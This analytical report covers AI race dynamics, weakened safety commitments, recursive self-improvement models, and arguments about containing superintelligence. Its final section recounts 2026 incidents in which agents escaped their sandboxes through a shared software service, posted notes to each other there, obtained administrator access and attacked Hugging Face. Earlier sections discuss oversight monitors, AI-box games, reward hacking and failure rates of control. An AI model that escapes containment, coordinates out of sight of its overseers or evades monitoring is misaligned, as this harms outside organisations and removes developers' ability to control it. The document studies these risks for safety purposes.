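|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The 75% excludes 173 new commitments. With them included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. The figure also weights every change equally, so abandoning a pledge to pause counts no more than dropping a minor reporting duty. Claude models did most of the initial coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, although two other models recoded a sample and found similar proportions.

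A developer might weaken a commitment because it has learned something. When the first frameworks were written, nobody had much practice at testing for catastrophic risks, and some of the early promises were probably unworkable. Anthropic's first major revision, from version 1.0 to 2.0, had 47 weakenings and 10 strengthenings. But developers were less open about weakenings than strengthenings, which counts against this innocent explanation. Zhu checked whether the company's own announcement or change log disclosed each change and its direction. Among revisions with such an account, 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings were not disclosed. Zhu infers no motive from this, and the people who write change logs may simply emphasize what they have added because they are proud of it.

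One of these edits changed Google DeepMind's threshold for models that accelerate AI development. The framework had defined it as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised text has only "historical rates" and no number, though the announcement described the capability levels as sharpened. Whatever the reason, it is now much harder for an outsider to establish that a model has reached the threshold.

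xAI's case is murkier because the company published no account of its revisions at all. Between February and August 2025 it weakened a commitment to external testing of its safeguards, and it replaced "would" with discretionary language in several places. Competition may have been the reason, but so may a lawyer's caution about firm promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also had seven experts grade nine companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades fit the 2013 model with private information, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions, but they could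 be explained equally well by the leaders having more money and staff to spend on safety.

The companies may also have created some of the pressure themselves. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that companies had spent years stalling regulation. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

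Tommy Shaffer Shane and Jess Whittlestone (2026) give a broader version of the competitive explanation in *Monitoring AI loss of control*. Bollinger and colleagues cite them for the concern that developers under competitive pressure quietly raise the level of risk at which they must act, release models without publishing safety evaluations and switch off safeguards between one generation of models and the next. The paper mainly argues for an observatory that would watch for loss of control, and Bollinger and colleagues draw on it for a worry shared among safety researchers. This worry gives investigators a useful list of things to look for, but to show that competition causes this behaviour, they would need to compare companies under more and less pressure, or the same company before and after a rival's release.

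The Midas Project, a non-profit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies seem to put the release first. One of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI defended the release. Cases like this show safety rules conflicting with a launch date. A company without rivals also has launch dates, but it can move them more easily.

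### The team that assessed catastrophic risks

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied this on 18 August, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. There appear to have been no job losses, and the team's former leader now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

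OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The new structure can also reasonably be defended on safety grounds, because engineers may never act on a central team's warnings. But no single group clearly has the job of looking at all the risks together and objecting to a release.

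The race explains this case only in part. Competition for customers and investors rewards a lean company, but that pressure differs from the one in the race models, which is the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first. An earlier reorganisation is even weaker evidence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved that team's seven members to other work. OpenAI had created the team, despite its name, to promote the company's mission of benefiting humanity, so its loss is not much of a guide to how carefully the company tested its models.

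### Training runs on hold

Racing developers don't always put speed first, as OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests. Its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after going uncaught for months. It also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for evidence that they were aligned. Many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

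Monitoring also takes computing power. According to the announcement, OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every step of text it produces. Automated investigators then examine the model's actions in suspicious cases, along with any available written reasoning (chain-of-thought monitoring). For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With the same chips, a developer that monitors everything therefore gets about 83% as much work done as one that monitors nothing.

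Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. It explained this as a judgement about risk and did not mention cost. A monitoring bill of that size is still an obvious expense for a hurried developer to cut, particularly since nothing visibly goes wrong on most days without monitoring.

OpenAI took these expensive precautions while its rivals kept working, so competition doesn't always stop a developer from being careful. But the company acted after its own models had attacked another business. Developers may readily take expensive precautions once an accident has shown them the danger, yet take too few beforehand. If the first serious accident were irreversible, precautions taken afterward would be too late to help. The delay was also short compared with the months that testing once took, and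 OpenAI later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra.

Companies have held back finished models too. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks for less than $50 a run. In June 2026 it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, so not all of the year's restraint was voluntary. Restricting a release costs a developer sales, but its own researchers can keep using the model, so precautions that apply inside the company slow a race most.

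### When AI does the research

So far, a developer that stops work for three months has fallen about three months behind, which a developer with a comfortable lead might accept. That could change if AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Good's machine that designs better machines is the extreme version. In the version now under way, people direct most of the work, while AI systems write code, run experiments and find cheaper ways to train a model. The developer uses those discoveries to train the next model, which does the same work better or in more copies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in 2026 that OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

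Whether a loop of this kind accelerates depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI systems supply more research labour, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work.

Suppose AI systems do all of a developer's research on a fixed number of chips, and in 12 months they do as much research as everyone before them, doubling the cumulative effort. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If each doubling of effort also doubles the systems' productivity, every doubling takes 12 months and progress stays exponential. If each multiplies productivity by 2.8, the second doubling takes about 8.5 months, the third 6 and the fourth just over 4. If each multiplies it by only 1.4, the doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. Progress is therefore faster than exponential only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles research productivity.

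Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the same condition using an equation that economists developed for the growth of ideas:

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

A is the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, C is the amount of computing power, and their product is the supply of AI research labour. δ measures how productive each researcher is. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work at once. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If C is constant, growth is exponential when the exponent on A is exactly 1 and faster than exponential when it is greater than 1, which requires λ to be greater than β.

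As Ord points out, this equation models AI systems that become cheaper to run, and therefore more numerous, without becoming more intelligent. That makes it conservative in one respect, but it is also generous because it treats labour as the only thing that improves with efficiency and has no separate term for experiments that take a long time.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Ord's own example supports this, since engineers have needed more and more labour to keep improving computer chips at a steady rate. But this shows only that β is greater than zero, and the loop fails to accelerate only if β is at least as large as λ. To settle the matter, researchers would have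 to measure both numbers for AI research.

Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability. Whether the gains look modest depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord uses this example to warn against reading much into the shape of any single curve. Neither scale is the true one, so Thorstad needs an independent reason for preferring the one on which progress looks slower.

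Bottlenecks are the more serious difficulty. A process can go no faster than a step that can't be sped up, so AI systems that write code instantly would still have to wait for a training run to finish. Ord's main contribution is to work out how this waiting affects the loop.

### How long one generation takes

Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the loop once. In the simplest equations, growth can reach infinity by a definite date, which is what a singularity means in mathematics. An early model by Ray Solomonoff shows what this would require. AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

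Nobody expects that to happen literally, and Ord proves that it depends on the generation time shrinking towards zero fast enough. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any period, so growth can be extremely fast but cannot reach a singularity, however much each generation achieves.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for the loop in which AI systems improve AI. Designing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but those gains should soon run out if the model itself doesn't change. In the path Ord finds most plausible, growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and becomes faster than exponential as AI systems shorten the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, growth becomes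 exponential again, but much steeper than before, and it eventually levels off at some limit.

Ruling out a singularity is therefore only mildly reassuring for developers trying to keep control, because ordinary exponential growth can still be very fast. If each generation of AI systems is 50% better than the last and takes 12 months, the systems improve 1.5-fold in a year. If each generation is still 50% better but takes one month, they improve about 130-fold.

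### What a three-month review then costs

The same figures show how recursive self-improvement changes what a developer gives up by taking a precaution. Suppose a developer reviews every new model for three months before using it to build the next one, while a rival with equally good methods skips the review.

| Generation time | Rival's progress during one review | Rival's progress in a year | Careful developer's progress in a year |
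|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 1 month | 3.4-fold | 130-fold | 3.4-fold |

The review takes three months in every row. When a generation takes 12 months, the review makes the cycle a quarter longer, which a developer might accept just to protect its reputation. When a generation takes one month, the review makes the cycle four times as long, and after a year the careful developer is far behind. A company that sincerely promised a three-month review when generations took a year would be under far more pressure to break that promise once they took a month.

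A lead gives some protection, because a developer three months ahead of a rival on the same path can do one full review and still be level with the rival when it finishes. The review uses up a 1.1-fold advantage in the slow case and a 3.4-fold advantage in the fast case. Ord notes that a winner-take-all outcome becomes more likely as the gap widens between a leader and a rival a few months behind. The lead therefore becomes more valuable at the same time as safety would require the developer to give it up.

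The developer could let research continue during the review, but then it would be reviewing a model already out of date. If that model turned out to be misaligned, the model would have spent the three months helping to build its successors. One danger of the loop that Ord lists is that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one.

AI systems could also shorten the review by doing much of the checking. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. Whether this is enough depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities work. Ord suspects that capabilities will advance faster than safety research, because companies and societies need time to deliberate and to see how a moderately powerful system behaves before they face a stronger one. Competition could also offset part of any improvement. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard,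 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), more productive safety research lowers the risk, but companies respond by racing faster, which offsets 26–34% of the safety gain.

### Whether research is speeding up

At the end of 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Even when models improved by playing against themselves or through a process resembling evolution, people defined the range of possible changes and the measure of success. This argument concerns how developers trained AI systems at the time, and it doesn't rule out a loop in which the systems make those decisions too.

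Accounts from 2026 suggest faster progress. OpenAI wrote in August that the most advanced models' capabilities were "rapidly accelerating", and Axios reported that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, but neither gave a figure for how much faster research had become. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to describe its progress as fast. Its "automated research intern" isn't conclusive evidence either, since an intern can save researchers a lot of work while they still choose the problems.

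METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has a more systematic measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Ord notes that time horizons for routine professional work on a computer have grown exponentially in recent years, and perhaps faster.

The longest tasks in this measure would take a person 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current version to estimate longer time horizons. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks of this kind, but Ord points out that it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, both of which research needs.

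A steeper curve wouldn't show what caused it either, because more computing power or better ideas from people could have the same effect. AI systems can do most of the coding without speeding up research much if people still supply the ideas and experiments take as long as before. To isolate the effect of the loop, an outsider would need to know how much of the research people still do and how long a developer takes between generations.

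None of this shows whether the condition for lasting acceleration holds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, points out that gains over a few generations need not compound over many. Ord goes further, arguing that in all but the simplest equations, no finite run of results can show whether growth will explode. Generation time is easier to observe, and Ord suggests that governments could require developers to report it, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. From that figure, outsiders could also judge how much progress a developer would lose to a three-month review, and so how strongly it would be tempted to skip one.

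## Why a system more capable than its overseers is hard to contain

A developer that hasn't verified what its system will pursue can still try to contain it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises four methods from Bostrom's 2014 book. "Boxing" limits the system's physical contact with the world or the information that passes in and out. "Stunting" gives the system inferior hardware or data. "Tripwires" shut it down automatically if it gets too dangerous, and "incentives" make it depend on a reward that people control. Several separate arguments, some much stronger than others, suggest that such limits would fail against a system far more capable than its overseers.

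### Usefulness against isolation

A superintelligence sealed in a room that nothing ever leaves could hardly harm anyone, but it would also be useless. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point with the example of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. To benefit from the system, people have to receive its answers and act on them, and the system affects the world through those actions. If a sealed system designs a drug and a company manufactures it, the system has changed what patients take, even though it had no access to outside machines or networks.

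One compromise is an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling one and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, they considered how to measure the system's accuracy, which questions are safe to ask, and whether it could manipulate the people questioning it. Accuracy is hard to judge because the questions on which the system would help most are often those on which people are least able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

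Operators could restrict the system further by allowing only yes-or-no answers, a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that Alfonseca and colleagues mention. This slows the flow of information, but 20 such answers are enough to pick out one of about a million alternatives. With enough questions, operators could extract a useful design this way, but they could also extract a harmful one.

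Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A simple program can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, however the prover found it, so the operators don't need to trust the prover. An Oracle AI, which only answers questions, could be both useful and fairly safe if its operators asked only questions whose answers are easy to check. But few valuable questions are like this. Testing a drug takes years, and a flaw in a business plan may appear only after a company has adopted it.

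Competition also discourages this design, because customers will pay more for an agent that does a job than for a system that describes how to do it. A developer that sells only answers loses revenue to rivals that sell agents. The 1966 argument about nations that restrict their machines applies equally to companies.

### The AI-box games

Someone has to decide what an Oracle AI may do, and the AI might persuade that person to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a role-playing game to test this. One player acts as the boxed AI and the other as its gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player may not use real bribes or threats, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so trickery doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can win by refusing to release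 the AI for two hours.

Yudkowsky still won the first two games as the AI. He gives the stakes as $10 in the first and $20 in the second, which took place in July 2002. He then played three games for more money, including one in which the gatekeeper offered $5,000. According to *AI in a Box Experiment*, a post on a personal blog, he won one of the three, for a total of three wins in five games. Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games with no time limit. According to LessWrong, the two men won many of their games but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI, and rewrote the rules after finding them lacking.

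These games are weak evidence about superintelligence. Yudkowsky never published his conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether he found a good argument or just wore people down. His gatekeepers had approached him, and people who volunteer for such a game may be unusually receptive to its ideas. Players are probably also more likely to write about a surprising win than about two hours of the gatekeeper refusing. Most importantly, the gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape if they gave in.

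Some of the differences suggest that a real system could be more persuasive than the AI players were. Those players were human, and a real system might have months to talk to its gatekeepers and many gatekeepers to choose from. The games show only that some people who feel sure they would refuse end up agreeing. Developers can guard against that by requiring several people to approve a release and by not letting those people talk to the system. Neither precaution would stop a system that finds a flaw in its sandbox, as some did in 2026, because it wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

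### A proof about universal checkers

Developers might prefer a program to a human as the gatekeeper, because a program can't get bored or be swayed by flattery. The program would inspect an AI system before it ran and predict whether the system would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every program and every input. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, such as running for ever when the first predicts that it will finish. The prediction would then be wrong, so no program can predict correctly in every case.

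Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a universal harm-checker would solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. T only calculates, with no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It runs T on I, and when T has finished, it does something that harms people.
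4. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and is harmless.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. A report of harm means that T finishes, and a report of no harm means that T runs for ever.
6. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist.

This reasoning applies to a superintelligent system if it could run any program that a computer can run, with input as complex as the state of the world, and if at least one of its possible actions is harmful. Containment here means a strategy that stops the system from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. No single algorithm can do this for every program and every input.

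### What the proof does not rule out

The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than its title states, because it concerns all possible programs and a developer wants to contain only one. Nobody can write a general test for whether programs finish, but a program that prints "hello" and then stops clearly does. Programmers prove much harder facts about particular pieces of software.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such proofs are available only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would have the whole world as its input. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove such a system harmless, but it is a separate argument about how hard the task is and doesn't follow from the theorem.

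Alfonseca and colleagues give the "busy beaver" as an example of a hard case. It is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues could name only a record holder among machines with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, because about 40 other machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled those cases in 2024 and proved that the record holder is a busy beaver. Mathematicians can therefore settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but these took decades even though the machines are far simpler than any AI system.

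The theorem also allows for a checker whose only errors are refusals of harmless systems. Suppose a program searches for an hour for a proof that a system is safe, and lets the system run only if it finds one. This checker always finishes, and if its proofs are right about the world, it never approves a harmful system. It fails to meet the theorem's definition of containment only because it also blocks some harmless systems. Its usefulness depends on how many systems it approves, so the conflict between usefulness and isolation remains. A developer in a race would find it especially hard to accept a refusal, knowing that the system might well be harmless.

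The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies to any software that can run arbitrary programs, including an ordinary web browser. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety, and that their phones have not started a nuclear war. They doubt that superintelligence would warrant the same practical confidence, but that doubt needs support from outside computability theory. The theorem also oversimplifies one part of the problem by assuming that programmers already have an exact definition of harm.

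Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containment is impossible in principle. They limited this claim to "total containment" in the 2021 version of the paper and added that approximate checkers could reduce the error rate to any level above zero. On that reading, the theorem means that containment always carries some risk, as nearly every safety measure does.

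### Speed, complexity and conflict

A more direct argument starts from the gap in ability. Yampolskiy asserts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control more intelligent agents". He also says that people by definition don't control a system that isn't algorithmic, giving neural networks as an example. But a lack of control in this sense doesn't show that a system is dangerous, since it would also apply to a spam filter built from a neural network, which its owner can delete at any time.

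Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, is more specific about what people would lose. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, counts five requirements for meaningful human control:

- Comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification, so that they can change what it pursues.
- Behavioural boundaries, which are limits on its conduct that the system actually keeps to.
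- Decision override, so that they can reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown, so that they can stop the system altogether.

This list is demanding, and an AI system that met only the last four requirements would already be under a good deal of control. Shareholders in a chemical company, for example, rarely understand its chemistry, but they can still replace its managers or close it. The first requirement supports the others, however, because overseers who can't tell what a decision will lead to don't know when to override it and may not realise that they need to shut anything down.

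To argue from speed, Aguirre compares people overseeing a faster AI to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. A 40-hour week of the executive's attention has to cover 2,000 hours of everyone else's work, or about a year. The staff can't wait that long for decisions, so they find ways to work around the executive, even though they mean well. Jack Clark of Anthropic calls this "quite persuasive" in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025). The staff share the executive's goals, so if the analogy holds, alignment alone would not keep people in charge.

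A slow overseer can control a fast system, though, if the system has to wait for approval. Banks hold large payments until a second person approves them, even though a computer could send the money at once. An AI system could likewise do reversible work at full speed and stop for approval before each irreversible step. The staff in Aguirre's story work around the executive because waiting slows them down, which matters mainly when competitors are not waiting. His argument from speed is therefore strongest in a race and much weaker for a developer that can accept delays.

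If an AI system's plan has a million interacting parts, an overseer has to rely on a summary, which the same system may have written. Patients who can't judge a surgeon's work are protected by other surgeons, who can recognise bad work and have a say in who may practise. If no human is as capable as the AI system, only other AI systems can fill that role, and developers would have to know that they can trust those systems.

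Aguirre also argues that control is adversarial and would pit people against a faster and more capable opponent, which he calls "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints". That claim is too strong, because a weaker side often wins when it starts with a large enough advantage. Prisons, for example, hold many people who are cleverer than their guards. Developers can copy an AI system, reset it, test it thousands of times and decide what it is connected to, while a system that is still contained can do none of this to them. How long these advantages last depends on how far the system's abilities come to exceed the developers' own, and on how many of the advantages developers give up to make the system more useful.

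If Aguirre is right, the first developer to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all, and winning the race would determine only who released it. In the terms of the 2013 race model, every team's safety level would be close to zero whatever precautions it took. Clark finds Aguirre's prediction credible partly because problems that Aguirre and others warned about for years, such as reward hacking, now occur in deployed systems. These problems support their claim that training produces aims nobody intended. They are weaker evidence that people could never contain a superintelligence, which nobody has yet been able to test.

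### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Researchers can at least test how well weaker AI systems oversee somewhat stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one model oversees another that tries to get past it. In one, the overseer inspects a program in which the other model may have planted a hidden fault. In another, it judges a debate. The third is the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a killer among them, and the fourth is a simulated escape from an AI company.

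"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fitted curves to the results and calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger in general ability. In chess, a player with that advantage can expect to score about ten times as many points as the opponent. Oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debates, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with the hidden faults and 9.4% in the simulated escape. The debate result is no better than the others, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Against still stronger models, the rates generally fall further.

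These are extrapolations from simplified games. The models were only following instructions to deceive, and the measure of general ability came from people's ratings of chatbots. In the simulated escape, a third model narrated the story and decided who had won, so the result depends on that model's judgment of plausibility.

The study also had an encouraging result: in every game except the one with hidden faults, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. Even in that game, more capable models were no better at hiding a fault, only more likely to write one that worked. The danger in these results comes from the gap in ability between the system and its overseer, which developers can narrow by strengthening their overseers as well as their systems.

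### Small risks, repeated

Even excellent containment can fail if developers rely on it often enough. Suppose the chance of failure in a single run is 1 in 100,000. Over 50,000 independent runs, the chance of no failures is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 39%.

| Chance of failure per run | 1,000 runs | 50,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 39% | more than 99.9% |
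| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Engels and colleagues write the same relationship as a formula for the probability of still being in control at time t:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

A safeguard can be described by its half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. The half-life depends on the chance of failure in each run and the time between runs. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure and a developer does 1,000 runs a day, the half-life is about 69 days. The developer can lengthen it by making each run safer or by doing fewer risky runs. In a race, all the competitors are adding runs at once.

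Other industries accept comparable figures. According to Engels and colleagues, the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour. Aviation can tolerate an occasional crash because investigators learn from it and other aircraft keep flying. The formula assumes that a single failure means losing control permanently, which is far worse than any plane crash. Most containment failures would probably be much less severe, and if people can recover from them, the risk per run could fall over time as developers fix what went wrong.

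The runs are not fully independent either. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a sandbox has a flaw that would let the model escape in every run, and no risk otherwise. Each run still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an escape, but the chance of at least one escape across all 50,000 runs is also only 1 in 100,000. Real cases lie between this extreme and full independence. Developers keep changing their models and sandboxes, and each change could introduce a new flaw.

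It is also very difficult to show that a risk is this small. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 test runs without a single failure, under conditions that match real use. Even those runs would be misleading if the system behaved well because it recognised the test. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence, and expert opinion is too divided to replace it. Engels and colleagues contrast Yann LeCun, who considers the probability of losing control negligible, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put it at 10–20%. If every new superhuman system carried a 10% risk, people would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh.

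### How containment could still work

Layering different safeguards can make the risk per run very small. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 runs and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together only once in a million runs. Over 50,000 runs, that gives the 4.9% chance of at least one such failure shown in the table. But it is difficult to keep the failures unrelated. If a single mistake disables all three once in 10,000 runs, the risk per run is about 1 in 10,000, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps. *On Controllability of AI* includes the objection that every protective layer makes the whole system more complex, which puts the system's own soundness in doubt. Simple safeguards of quite different kinds are therefore better than many similar ones.

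Repeated attempts can help the overseers too. If they have only a 5% chance of noticing each attempt to get past a safeguard, they have a 92% chance of noticing at least one of 50. A system could avoid this by waiting until it was almost sure to succeed, but it would have to behave well in the meantime, and its developers could use that time to improve their safeguards.

Trusted weaker systems can do much of the checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposed methods, including having models debate each other or criticise their own answers. In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone or people without help. People would find it much harder to correct for a model that deliberately misleads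 them than for one that merely makes mistakes.

Overseers can also pool their judgements. In the method from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), each overseer scores an agent's proposed action and a baseline action, and the proposed action's penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores. If three overseers give the baseline 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 and the proposed action 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.6. One alarmed overseer can produce a large penalty even if the other two notice little. The paper offers formal safety guarantees for agents that work in many steps, which most earlier oversight methods lack. But if none of the overseers can see what is wrong with an action, the penalty is zero.

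Proofs can also help if developers apply them to the container instead of the AI system. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is harmless, but a small program that passes on only certain kinds of output is far easier to verify, and its proven properties hold however capable the AI system is. The proof doesn't cover the hardware the program runs on or the people who read the output. Aguirre accepts that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and made more capable gradually, might in theory lead to a superintelligence that people control. He thinks this would require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices".

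Developers could also decline to build the systems that are hardest to contain. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system that only designs proteins, even brilliantly, lacks the autonomy and generality, and its overseers have far less behaviour to check.

Increasing capability in small steps helps because each generation of trusted systems can oversee the next. Engels and colleagues model this as a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose the final system is 1,000 Elo points more capable than the first overseer, and the task favours overseers enough that they beat an equally capable opponent 99% of the time. If the first overseer checks the final system directly, it succeeds only 24% of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, each step succeeds about 97% of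 the time, and all five succeed about 85% of the time.

The chain works only because the task favours the overseer. On a task where equally capable opponents are evenly matched, the direct check succeeds 0.3% of the time and the five-step chain less than 0.1%, because the overseer will probably lose at each step. Developers would therefore need to know whether their task favours the overseer before relying on a chain. They would also need time to verify each new overseer before using it to check the next, and a rival that went straight to the final system would get there first.

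## The containment failures of 2026

The AI systems that escaped their test environments in 2026 were far from superintelligent. The largest case began at OpenAI, whose agents spent about two months finding ways out of their sandboxes before they attacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had confirmed that agents in their own tests had acted against real organisations.

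### From a missing file to an attack

Many of the sandboxes in which OpenAI trained and tested agents had no direct internet access. Agents could still install software through a shared internal service, and they eventually got out through it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the software service and failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

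By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

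The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Investigators found the next day that agents had obtained administrator access to it. OpenAI blocked the flaw they had used, withdrew a shared credential and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. These changes closed one route into one service, but when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, it used the same models on the same kind of tasks, and they could still reach the service. By 8 July agents had found another route to the internet and set up another message board.

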